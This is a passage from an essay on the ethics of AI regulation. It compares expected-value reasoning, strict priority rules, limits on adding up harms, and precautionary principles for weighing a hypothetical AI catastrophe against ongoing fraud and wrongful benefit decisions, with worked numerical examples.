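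The main reply is that the present may be an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each later one, removing this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from 800*v* to 1,000*v*, a gain equal to the value of 200 centuries. Some people expect risk to fall this sharply because well-controlled AI could help prevent other disasters, or because people might settle other planets. Thorstad answers that the drop would have to be very steep and that its defenders haven't shown it is likely. He seems right about this, since a technology that could make later centuries safer could also add new dangers.

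His argument reduces only the value of future generations. The hypothetical catastrophe's $5 trillion covers 500,000 people alive now, so its break-even probability with fraud stays at 1 in 5,000 whether humanity lasts another century or another million years.

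## Giving one kind of harm strict priority

Under expected value, any harm can outweigh any other if it is large or likely enough. Some people reject this for certain pairs of harms and think one should take priority whatever the amounts. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Similarly, many Olympic medal tables rank a country with one gold above a country with fifty silvers and no golds, and count silvers only to break ties in golds.

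A strict priority rule can favor either kind of harm. A regulator could do everything possible about catastrophes before spending anything on fraud, or everything possible about violations of rights before spending anything on catastrophes.

### Catastrophe first

The best-known rule for putting catastrophe first comes from Bostrom, the philosopher who drew the grid of scope and severity. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) classes a stolen car as a personal and endurable harm, a fatal car crash as personal and crushing, and genocide as local and crushing. Existential risks are those that are crushing and affect all or almost all future generations. Bostrom's definition, like Grey and Segerie's, covers permanent damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so it includes some futures in which people survive, such as one where civilization collapses and never recovers.

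Bostrom's rule, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule gives avoiding existential catastrophe lexical priority, so the amount of fraud in the world could matter only when choosing between options with exactly the same chance of catastrophe. But Bostrom calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb" and says it is "not a principle of absolute validity", since there are other moral ends. He also limits it to decisions made out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. A stricter reading of him is understandable, because his summary for policymakers says one can make a moral case that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good".

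Bostrom defends the rule by counting the expected value of future lives. He estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 more lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Anyone who thinks the future is worth much less, as Thorstad does, can accept this method and still reject the priority Bostrom gives to existential risk, whereas under a truly lexical rule the size of the future wouldn't matter.

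In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that maxipok assumes most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They argue that people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. Because maxipok counts every future without an existential catastrophe as "OK", it cannot distinguish a fair society from a much worse one that also avoids such a catastrophe.

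Maxipok is little help to the hypothetical regulator. The catastrophe the regulator is trying to prevent would kill 500,000 people in one country. It would belong beside genocide in Bostrom's grid, as crushing in severity but local in scope. Maxipok would give preventing it no priority over preventing fraud unless the deaths also made extinction or permanent collapse more likely. A regulator that wants to put mass death first needs a different rule, such as minimizing the annual chance of the catastrophe and considering fraud only to break ties.

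### Rights first

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave equal basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest, lexical priority over economic and social gains. Under this ranking, a government may not take away some people's votes to make everyone richer, and may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. Rawls meant the ranking to apply in reasonably favorable conditions, and he was not comparing liberty with survival.

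His ranking doesn't clearly give priority to preventing ongoing AI harms. Discrimination in hiring falls under a separate principle about fair access to jobs, which he placed below the basic liberties. A catastrophe that permanently ended self-government would also destroy the liberties he put first.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. A sheriff whose only goal was to minimize violations of rights might frame an innocent man to calm a murderous mob. Under a side constraint, he may not frame the man, even if the mob then violates more rights than the framing would have.

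Suppose the regulator could scan the private messages of all 50 million residents for signs of dangerous AI use, and this would cut the highest estimate of the catastrophe's annual chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. At that estimate, the scanning would save an average of 250 lives a year. If scanning people's messages without cause violates their rights, a side constraint rules it out. Nozick did not say whether such constraints still hold in the case that matters most here, when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror". He wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

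Side constraints also don't determine how many investigators should work on fraud, because they limit the regulator's own conduct, and scammers are the ones violating the victims' rights. Wrong benefit decisions are different because the state makes them. Nozick opposed redistributive taxation and would not have recognized a right to benefits, but someone who recognizes more rights than he did could forbid the state to use a tool it knows will wrongly cut off some people's benefits.

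Putting rights first can be compatible with guarding against catastrophes. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that people in the distant future already have a moral status as "expected persons", and therefore have at least some rights now. If he is right, a government that ignored a threat to their existence or freedom could be failing to respect their rights.

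### The objection to adding up

At the regulator's break-even point, 400,000 losses of $2,500 count as equal to 100 deaths. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to equate them, no matter how carefully the prices are chosen.

T. M. Scanlon gave the standard example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An accident in a television station's transmitter room has trapped a worker under electrical equipment. His hand is crushed, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. Anyone who adds up the viewers' disappointment must conclude that the worker should wait if enough people are watching.

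One explanation is that no one experiences a hundred million disappointments, since each viewer misses only fifteen minutes of football. Rawls and Nozick both argued along these lines that adding up harms across people ignores the separateness of persons. Another explanation, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, is that even weighing such trivial complaints against the worker's suffering disrespects him.

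Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, uses the first explanation to defend aggregation. He argues that if separate people each have independent value, five people tortured to death is five times as bad as one, and a theory that denies this fails to count four of them. His reply works well for equal harms but is less convincing in the transmitter room, where people can agree that every viewer counts and still think no number of viewers could justify delaying the worker's rescue.

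### Which AI harms are comparable to death

Few people want to stop adding up harms altogether, because a regulator would then have to save one person from death instead of a million from losing their legs. Limited aggregation is a compromise. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues that saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one from death, but that preventing very minor harms cannot, however many people suffer them. On his view, each person's claim to help depends on what they stand to lose. A decision-maker compares each claim with the strongest competing one, ignores those that are far weaker and adds up the rest.

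It is hard to decide which claims are far weaker. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) proposes counting a claim if one could sympathize with the claimant's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* uses a related test, based on whether someone would have a duty to bear the smaller harm to spare a stranger the larger one. People have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, but not to give up their legs, so lost legs count against a death and headaches don't.

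Neither philosopher developed his test for AI harms, but the regulator can apply it to its own cases. Most people would say that someone must give up $2,500 if that is the only way to save a stranger dying in front of them, so the typical fraud loss doesn't count against a death. A lost home is harder to classify, though few people think anyone has a duty to become homeless for a stranger. A parent surely has no duty to let the authorities take a child away for years, so that harm counts. A permanent illness also counts because it resembles the loss of a limb.

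The test should apply to the loss's effect on the victim, not to the amount lost. A household living on $12,500 a year that loses $2,500 has lost a fifth of its income and could be evicted.

Limited aggregation changes the order of the regulator's ongoing harms. Measured in money, fraud is worse than wrong benefit decisions, with losses of $1 billion compared with $420 million. But when the regulator compares each with deaths, the typical fraud loss doesn't count, however many victims there are, while the lasting losses of 300 households from wrong benefit decisions still do. Fraud would still count to the extent that some victims lost their homes or health. The regulator doesn't know how many did, and that number matters far more here than the $1 billion.

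Lazar discusses an awkward consequence, which is that the order of two programs can depend on a third, even one the regulator knows it won't choose. Suppose a $2,500 loss is close enough in severity to losing a home to count against it, and losing a home is close enough to a death, but a $2,500 loss is too far from a death. If the regulator is choosing only between preventing fraud and preventing evictions, enough small frauds can outweigh the evictions. Once a life-saving program joins the list, the small frauds may no longer count at all, which can change the order of fraud and evictions. Someone could therefore change an official ranking by adding an item to the agenda.

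### When the claims are only risks

So far, the objection to adding up losses across people favors putting catastrophe first, because it stops small losses from outweighing deaths. But a policy against catastrophe usually spares each person only a small risk of death, and a person's claim to be spared a small risk may also be weak.

Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates the problem in an earlier version of her argument, *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). A doctor has five doses of medicine. Bernard is ill and will almost certainly die without all five. Five healthy people could each take one dose as a vaccine. Without the vaccine, exactly one of them will develop the disease, but nobody knows which.

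Bernard's claim is much stronger when judged beforehand, or *ex ante*, because he faces almost certain death while each of the others faces a 1 in 5 chance of the disease. But the five people's small individual risks together make one death certain, so one person will die whichever option the doctor chooses. The claims are therefore equal when judged by outcomes, or *ex post*.

Curran (2025) applies both ways of judging to AI in *Longtermism and aggregation*. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and funding the research would halve that risk. On average the research would save fifty lives, so by expected value he should fund it.

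If he judges the claims beforehand, he weighs saving each patient from almost certain death against reducing each resident's risk by 1 in 2 million. Curran argues that so small a risk doesn't count against near-certain death. In her example, a man can save a choking child only by crossing a road, where there is a tiny chance that an unseen car will kill him, and most people think he has to cross.

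Judging by outcomes put the vaccine level with Bernard's treatment, but Curran argues that it doesn't do the same for the research, because the vaccine was certain to save somebody and the research is not. If each resident had an independent risk of dying, Arthur could expect about fifty more deaths without his donation, and the people who would die would have strong claims. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone in the country or no one, and without the donation, by far the most likely result is that nobody dies. She therefore discounts each resident's claim almost to nothing, so the ten patients again have the stronger claims.

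Looking beyond the case of one philanthropist, Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, also disputes the claim that people with a wide range of moral views should accept that the far future takes priority. If a duty to prevent rare catastrophes depends on adding up tiny risks across huge populations, people who object to adding up risks in this way have no reason to accept that duty.

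Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts limited aggregation but rejects Curran's conclusion. In his main example, a hundred Texans will certainly die unless someone saves them, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed. Francis thinks we should remove the risk to New York, which saves 800 people on average, rather than save the Texans.

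He first objects to judging people's claims before the outcome is known. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so if such small risks don't count, the rescuer must save Ted and let the 800 die. Hardly anyone would accept this. The example doesn't fully answer Curran, because 800 people are certain to die in the lottery, while probably nobody will die in her case. Francis argues separately that the usual way of judging by outcomes fails to respect the separateness of persons, and that anyone who wants to avoid both faults has to count small risks of death against certain death.

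Another reply is that a decision-maker could first ask whether the harm itself, death, is serious enough to count, and only then discount each claim for its improbability. Curran answers with the example of a flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route saves many travelers time but creates a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If death counts in full when the decision-maker compares the claims, the travelers' convenience never counts, and nobody may fly there. Her example shows that a small risk of death shouldn't exclude trivial claims from consideration, but not that such a risk should count for nothing when compared with other deaths.

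Curran acknowledges that her argument might also exclude spending on natural disasters, and that some readers will see this as a reason to reject limits on adding up harms. They would have a point, because a government that never maintained flood defenses while it had patients to treat would be failing in an ordinary duty. She ends by suggesting that perhaps no moral theory can consistently put saving the man ahead of many trivial complaints and still permit us to address catastrophic risks.

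Her argument also depends on the intervention changing each person's risk very little. If the chance of everyone dying within ten years were 10 percent, and a policy could halve it, each person's risk would fall by five percentage points, giving each person a strong claim by any of these tests.

Most ongoing AI harms also differ from those facing Arthur's ten patients, because nobody knows in advance who will suffer them. Suppose three million of the regulator's households receive benefits, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance this year of a lasting loss from a wrong decision. On the highest estimate, each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in the catastrophe. A risk of death is hardly irrelevant just because a risk of serious illness is ten times higher. The gap is much wider if we judge by outcomes, because about 300 households will certainly suffer, while the catastrophe kills nobody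 in 999 years out of 1,000.

### One in a billion, and where to stop

Strict priority has a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on any view about adding up harms. Suppose the regulator puts catastrophe first and can afford only one of two programs. The first lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe that would kill 500,000 people by one in a billion. This saves 0.0005 lives a year on average, worth $5,000 at $10 million a life. The second program ends all AI fraud and saves $1 billion a year. Under strict priority, the regulator must choose the first program, and would have to even if the second saved $100 billion a year.

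Ties won't help fraud victims either, because two programs almost never change the probability of a catastrophe by exactly the same amount. The regulator will therefore almost never get as far as comparing their effects on fraud. It can also nearly always find another study or inspection that lowers the risk a little, so it can never finish reducing the risk. Rawls's first principle avoids this problem because a country can secure equal basic liberties and then move on to his second principle.

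One defense is that no real probability is that small. Bostrom points out that when an analysis yields a tiny risk, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the work is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but it doesn't help with small reductions in risk, which are common even when the risk itself is large.

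The obvious remedy is a cut-off. The regulator could give the catastrophe strict priority only if its chance of happening in a given year is at least 1 in 10,000, and otherwise rank the two harms by expected loss.

| Annual chance | Average deaths a year | Strict priority | Strict priority with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0005 | Catastrophe first | Fraud first |
| 1 in 10,001 | 49.995 | Catastrophe first | Fraud first |
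| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | Catastrophe first | Catastrophe first |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | Catastrophe first | Catastrophe first |

The cut-off solves the one-in-a-billion case, but the order now flips between the two middle rows. They differ by 0.005 deaths a year, worth $50,000, and this difference decides which harm has priority for the whole budget. No adviser can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10,001, and an adviser who wanted a particular result could get it by changing the estimate slightly.

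The result also depends on the period over which the regulator measures risk. A risk of 1 in 50,000 a year is below the cut-off of 1 in 10,000, but over a decade it comes to about 1 in 5,000. If the regulator kept the same cut-off but planned ten years at a time, the same danger would gain strict priority.

Putting rights first causes the same problem. If preventing even one wrong benefit decision outranked any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, the regulator would have to prevent all 30,000 errors before spending anything on a danger that might kill 500 people a year on average. If it also refused to run any risk of violating a right, it could not approve anything. Lazar notes that anyone who drives to the store for popcorn and chocolate runs some risk of killing an innocent person, and that this is acceptable. Yet if people make enough such trips, someone will be killed. Similarly, a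 regulator might reasonably approve a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining someone's life. If it approved 10,000 such systems with independent risks, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one person's life being ruined.

### Repairs

Bostrom's wording suggests the easiest fix, which is to treat the priority as a default. The regulator would normally deal with catastrophic risks first but could make an exception when a program to reduce them would achieve almost nothing. It would need a way to recognize those cases, and the obvious way is to compare expected losses.

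Lazar defends a weaker form of strict priority. On his view, some harms are so much smaller than a death that no number of them can outweigh it, but they can outweigh a low enough probability of death, because the reason to prevent a harm must weaken as the harm becomes less likely. He argues that people can keep this priority for choices with known outcomes and extend it to risky ones without giving it up over the long run. The regulator would then put preventing a person's near-certain death ahead of preventing many small frauds, but could ignore a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of death.

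The philosopher Alec Walen has suggested that the weight of a weaker claim could decline gradually as the gap to the strongest competing claim grows, instead of dropping to zero at one point. A regulator could apply this idea to probabilities, for example by giving the catastrophe no extra weight at 1 in 100,000 a year and steadily more as the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A tiny change in an estimate would then cause only a tiny change in the ranking. However, the priority would no longer be strict, because at any probability in that range, enough fraud could outweigh the catastrophe.

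A regulator that wants to keep a strict order can set an achievable goal. It could promise to bring the annual chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 and then turn to fraud. The figure would still be arbitrary, and someone would have to judge when the regulator had reached it, but the regulator would eventually address fraud. Setting aside a minimum budget for each harm is a less strict version of the same idea.

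The clearest sign that a strict ranking has gone wrong is that the lower-ranked concern never receives any resources. One test is to ask how large fraud would have to become before the regulator moved a single investigator to it. If no amount would be enough, the regulator could stop measuring fraud without changing any of its decisions. Even an absolute ban on scanning everyone's messages passes this test, because it rules out one method and leaves the regulator's staff free to work on every kind of harm.

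## Taking precautions against irreversible loss

Expected value and strict priority with a cut-off both need an estimate of the catastrophe's annual probability, and the regulator's advisers disagree about it by a factor of 100. Precautionary principles are meant for this situation, because they call for protection against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Their supporters point to cases in which waiting for proof led to serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

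### What triggers precaution, and what follows

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how bad a harm must be, how much evidence is needed and what the government should then do. Governments adopted the best-known version in 1992, in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this version, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't oblige anyone to act. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version, under which governments should take precautions and whoever proposes an activity has the burden of proof.

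Scholars have since proposed more exact rules. The legal scholar Sunstein proposed one for catastrophic harm, and his later *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) discusses one for irreversible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases that meet four conditions. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* requires precautions to be proportionate but sets no universal threshold. In a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for ruin, a total loss that nobody could recover from.

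| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | Uncertainty doesn't excuse delaying cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions; the proponent has the burden of proof |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | A loss nobody can undo | Its timing, size and likelihood may be uncertain | Pay extra to keep options open |
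| Sunstein's earlier rule, catastrophic harm | A catastrophic worst case | No reliable probability needed | Take special measures, with attention to their cost |
| Gardiner | An unacceptable worst case | A realistic threat of unknown likelihood | Choose the option with the least bad worst case |
| Steel | Varies with the context | Varies with the context | Take the cheapest precaution that the same rule doesn't also forbid |
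| Taleb and colleagues | Ruin that can spread worldwide | A plausible threat | Don't proceed without near-certainty of safety |

Irreversibility is a poor trigger for precautions unless someone defines it. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Sunstein thinks environmentalists have two more useful ideas in mind. The first is that an irreversible step removes choices people may want later, which justifies paying to keep them open. The second is that some things we can lose, such as a species, differ in kind from anything that might replace them. He doesn't think this makes them infinitely valuable, and unlike the first idea, it doesn't give a government a way to calculate how much to spend.

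### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits can favor irreversible steps too often because it ignores what people will learn later. This is true even if people aren't especially afraid of risk.

Suppose an AI system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 0.2 probability that the system is harmful, and its developer learns whether it is after the first period. If it is harmful, keeping it causes a loss of 80 in the second period instead of a benefit of 10.

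| Choice | First period | Second period if safe | Second period if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 10 | 10 | −80 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer can withdraw the system, deploying now is best, because waiting only gives up the first 10. If withdrawal is impossible, waiting is best, because it is worth 8, while deploying now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 2. A committee that considered only whether to deploy now or never would wrongly approve the system, because deploying now is still better than never deploying. With these payoffs, the committee would make this mistake whenever the probability of harm is between 12.5 and about 22 percent.

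The value of waiting depends on learning something. If the developer learned nothing during the first period, deploying in the second would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −8. A developer who waited would then do best never to deploy, for a total of 0, so deploying at once, for a total of 2, would be better. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8. Arrow and Fisher called this gain "quasi-option value", a form of option value that comes from new information.

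Imperfect information is worth less. If tests caught only half of harmful systems and never raised a false alarm, the value of waiting would fall back to 0. The tests would have to catch more than five in eight harmful systems for waiting to be better than deploying immediately and irreversibly.

When a pause is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, the regulator learns almost nothing from a year without one, because even an adviser who puts the annual chance at 1 in 1,000 expects 99.9 percent of years to pass without one. The regulator would have to learn from safety research, tests or investigations of smaller failures, so a pause during which nobody does this work has little option value.

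The case for waiting also depends on the losses that delay would cause. In the example, waiting beats irreversible deployment by 6, so the developer should deploy now if delay causes more than 6 in other losses. Some of those losses may also be irreversible. If a diagnostic system would prevent 200 deaths in its first year, delaying it by a year for testing would mean that those 200 patients die.

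The effects of delaying regulation can be irreversible too. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn", a policy some people favored for climate change, with "act, then learn", under which governments take early precautions because the damage may be permanent by the time they understand it. AI developers face a similar choice when they release a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It may therefore need to test a model more before releasing the weights than before offering the model as an online service, even if the probability of harm is the same. Online services can also become hard to withdraw, for example if a benefits office dismisses the staff who used to do the work.

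### The argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that comparing averages doesn't work when a loss prevents any further choices. A gambler might repeatedly stake everything he owns on a bet with a 99 percent chance of doubling his money and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. Each bet nearly doubles his money on average, but after 100 bets he has only about a 37 percent chance of having any left. Once he loses, he has nothing to stake, so he can't win the money back.

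If the chance of ruin is *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls toward zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. Taleb and colleagues conclude that societies shouldn't accept such risks for the sake of ordinary benefits. They don't apply this rule to harms that stay local, even severe ones, because the rest of the world can survive and recover. They also argue that where risks are fat-tailed, a long safe record is poor evidence of safety.

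The formula is correct, but how long it takes for ruin to become likely depends heavily on the annual risk. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of ruin over 1,000 years, while 1 in 100,000 gives only about 1 percent. The risk may also fall. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every year, the total chance of ruin over all future years would be only about 1 in 500. These figures are a good reason to reduce a risk quickly, but they don't show that accepting it for a few years makes ruin inevitable.

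Refusing a technology may also leave some risk of ruin, for instance if well-controlled AI could have helped stop a pandemic. A rule against any chance of ruin would then forbid both using the technology and refusing it. The invented catastrophe, which kills one resident in a hundred, would meet Taleb and colleagues' definition of ruin only if the same failure could spread from country to country until nobody was left to contain it.

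### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner's rule is a restricted form of "maximin", the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Without restrictions, maximin can give absurd results. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15. Gardiner therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, adapted from Rawls. The regulator can check these conditions against two of the harms it is ranking.

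| Condition | Catastrophe | Wrong benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The likelihoods are unknown or very insecure | Met: advisers differ by a factor of 100 | Not met: about 30,000 errors and 300 lasting losses occur every year |
| Decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | Probably met for a short safety test, but not for a ban on all advanced AI | Doubtful: checking every decision by hand could delay payments that families need |
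| The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes | Met: 500,000 deaths | Met for the 300 households |
| The threat is realistic | Disputed | Met |

The conditions don't support maximin for the existing benefit decisions, but the regulator doesn't need it. The regulator knows roughly what errors in these decisions cost, so it can compare that sum with the cost of better checks. But nobody knows the error rate of a new benefits system before it is in use. The office could run the new system beside human staff for six months, without letting it stop any payments, and compare the results.

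Whether the catastrophe meets the conditions depends on the proposed precaution and on whose evidence the regulator believes. Someone also has to decide what counts as "unacceptable". The Wingspread statement calls for an open, democratic process that includes those who may be affected. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) defends precaution on political rather than moral grounds, which suits a judgment a public authority makes for people who disagree.

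Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that other rules would give the same answer. The regulator's figures support this objection. If a safeguard could eliminate the catastrophe for $10 million a year, it would be worth buying on expected value even at the lowest estimate, an annual loss of $50 million. At $1 billion a year, the advisers would disagree about buying it, and Gardiner's rule would help only if the regulator really did care little about a sum as large as the country's annual fraud losses.

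*There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim to have found a core that matches people's intuitions about precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that do not fit on a single scale from weak to strong. This objection is less damaging, because a rule can be useful without capturing everything people call precaution.

The first condition may also be the wrong basis for precaution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion justifies precaution better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. It also develops versions of precaution that give worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. If this is right, precaution can be justified even when the odds are known. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a wrong benefit decision will ruin a household could deserve more weight than its expected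 harm suggests.

### Precautions that cause harm

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid the steps they require, because precautions carry their own risks. The scheme to scan 50 million residents' messages for dangerous AI use might prevent mass death, but it could also give a future government the means to identify and silence its opponents. A rule that required action against every plausible irreversible harm would both require and prohibit the scanning. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

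One reply is to ignore any threat with too little evidence behind it. Steel answers that this fails whenever there is also enough evidence for the precaution's own dangers, as there surely would be for the abuse of surveillance. The philosopher Per Sandin replies instead that a precaution is always against a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, even though the drugs may help resistant bacteria evolve. Steel objects that this gives no reason to ignore resistance when deciding whether to prescribe them.

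A third reply is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. That would weaken the case for regulation, because a government that restricts a chemical or scans messages is responsible for the harm those measures cause.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that Steel's solution, proportionality, has two parts. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency favors the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. If any plausible, lasting harm is enough to trigger the regulator's action, the scanning fails the consistency test. Inspecting the few companies that train the most capable models might pass, because it doesn't expose everyone's private life.

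This is the best of the four replies because it makes officials look for a less harmful precaution. It helps less when every option, including doing nothing, could cause a lasting harm. The regulator would then have to raise its threshold for harm or evidence until the rule gave a single answer, and whoever chose that threshold would largely determine the answer.

Precautionary rules can also contradict each other. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake may be dying, and adding iron acetate to it might help but would harm animals that drink there. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Scientists are divided between three opinions:

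| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Minimax regret is based on how far each choice could fall short of the best one available. Adding iron could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding iron, so adding iron is better under this rule. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary, so officials who say they are "following the precautionary principle" have not yet explained their choice.

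### Peterson's charge of incoherence

Peterson (2007) begins *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* with a London drug trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill. His formal objection, published a year earlier, is that precaution conflicts with other reasonable requirements for making decisions.

Suppose the precautionary principle requires people to always prefer the option less likely to be fatal when two options could end in equally bad deaths. Peterson also assumes that if an option's non-fatal outcomes become slightly worse, some reduction in its chance of death would exactly make up for it. A person would then be indifferent between the original option and the new one. But the new one is less likely to be fatal, so the principle requires her to prefer it, which contradicts her indifference.

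The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's version of the principle is inadequate, and that people who think deaths can't be compared with other losses needn't accept the assumption about trade-offs. A regulator that used the second reply to refuse all such trade-offs would return to strict priority and its one-in-a-billion problem. The first reply is stronger because precaution based on option value involves trade-offs from the start, and the other versions don't have to treat every tiny difference in the chance of death as decisive. Peterson's proof is therefore a good reason to reject one strict rule, but it doesn't refute precaution in general.

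He leaves room for precaution in deciding what officials should believe. One such approach, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hans Jonas, gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that always discounting good news distorts people's picture of the world. The regulator would be more transparent if it recorded the advisers' estimates unchanged and stated separately how much extra protection it wants.

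### Precaution for rights and everyday harms

One could argue that precaution doesn't apply to ongoing harms. Officials can act on fraud without a special principle for uncertain threats, because they already know that fraud happens. Lawyers often use "prevention" for known dangers and "precaution" for uncertain ones.

The line is less clear in practice. Asbestos was already harming people while officials waited for proof of the cause. Similarly, everyone agrees that fraud and wrong benefit decisions exist, but nobody knows how much of the fraud AI causes or how many victims suffer lasting losses. An official who postponed cheap protections until researchers settled those questions would make the mistake that the United Nations text warns against. That text covers only the environment, but San Francisco's precautionary rule, which Sunstein quotes, covers damage to "people or nature".

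Some critics of the focus on extinction also use precautionary arguments. In 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, proposed requiring companies to show that their systems do no harm, rather than leaving the public to find the harm afterwards. In 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist.

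Their argument is strongest for rights that are hard to regain. If a police force records the faces of everyone at a protest, it can switch off the cameras the next day, but the protesters can't change their faces or be sure that every copy of the data is gone. Officials who rely on the system may also resist giving it up, and small intrusions can accumulate until nobody can reverse them. In the two-period example, such a system belongs in the row where withdrawal is impossible, even though the cameras can be switched off. A moratorium has drawbacks too, because the same cameras might have found a missing child.

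Precaution goes wrong when people apply it to only one side of a choice. A health official makes this mistake by blocking a diagnostic tool because it might harm patients, without counting those who will die undiagnosed. A developer makes it by treating every possible delay to a cure as a reason against regulation while demanding proof of any danger from its own model. A fair comparison requires applying the same standard of evidence to the risks of acting and of waiting, and considering whether each loss could be undone.

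Suppose the regulator considers freezing all new AI models for a year, including one that banks could use to cut the $1 billion in fraud by a fifth. Even if the freeze removed all risk of catastrophe that year, its expected benefit would be $50 million on the lowest estimate and $5 billion on the highest. It would also cost fraud victims $200 million, and some of them might lose homes that a later refund wouldn't restore. Exempting the banks' model could avoid most of this harm with little extra risk, but the regulator will consider this only if it has counted the harm to fraud victims.

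## Rating both kinds of harm on one scale

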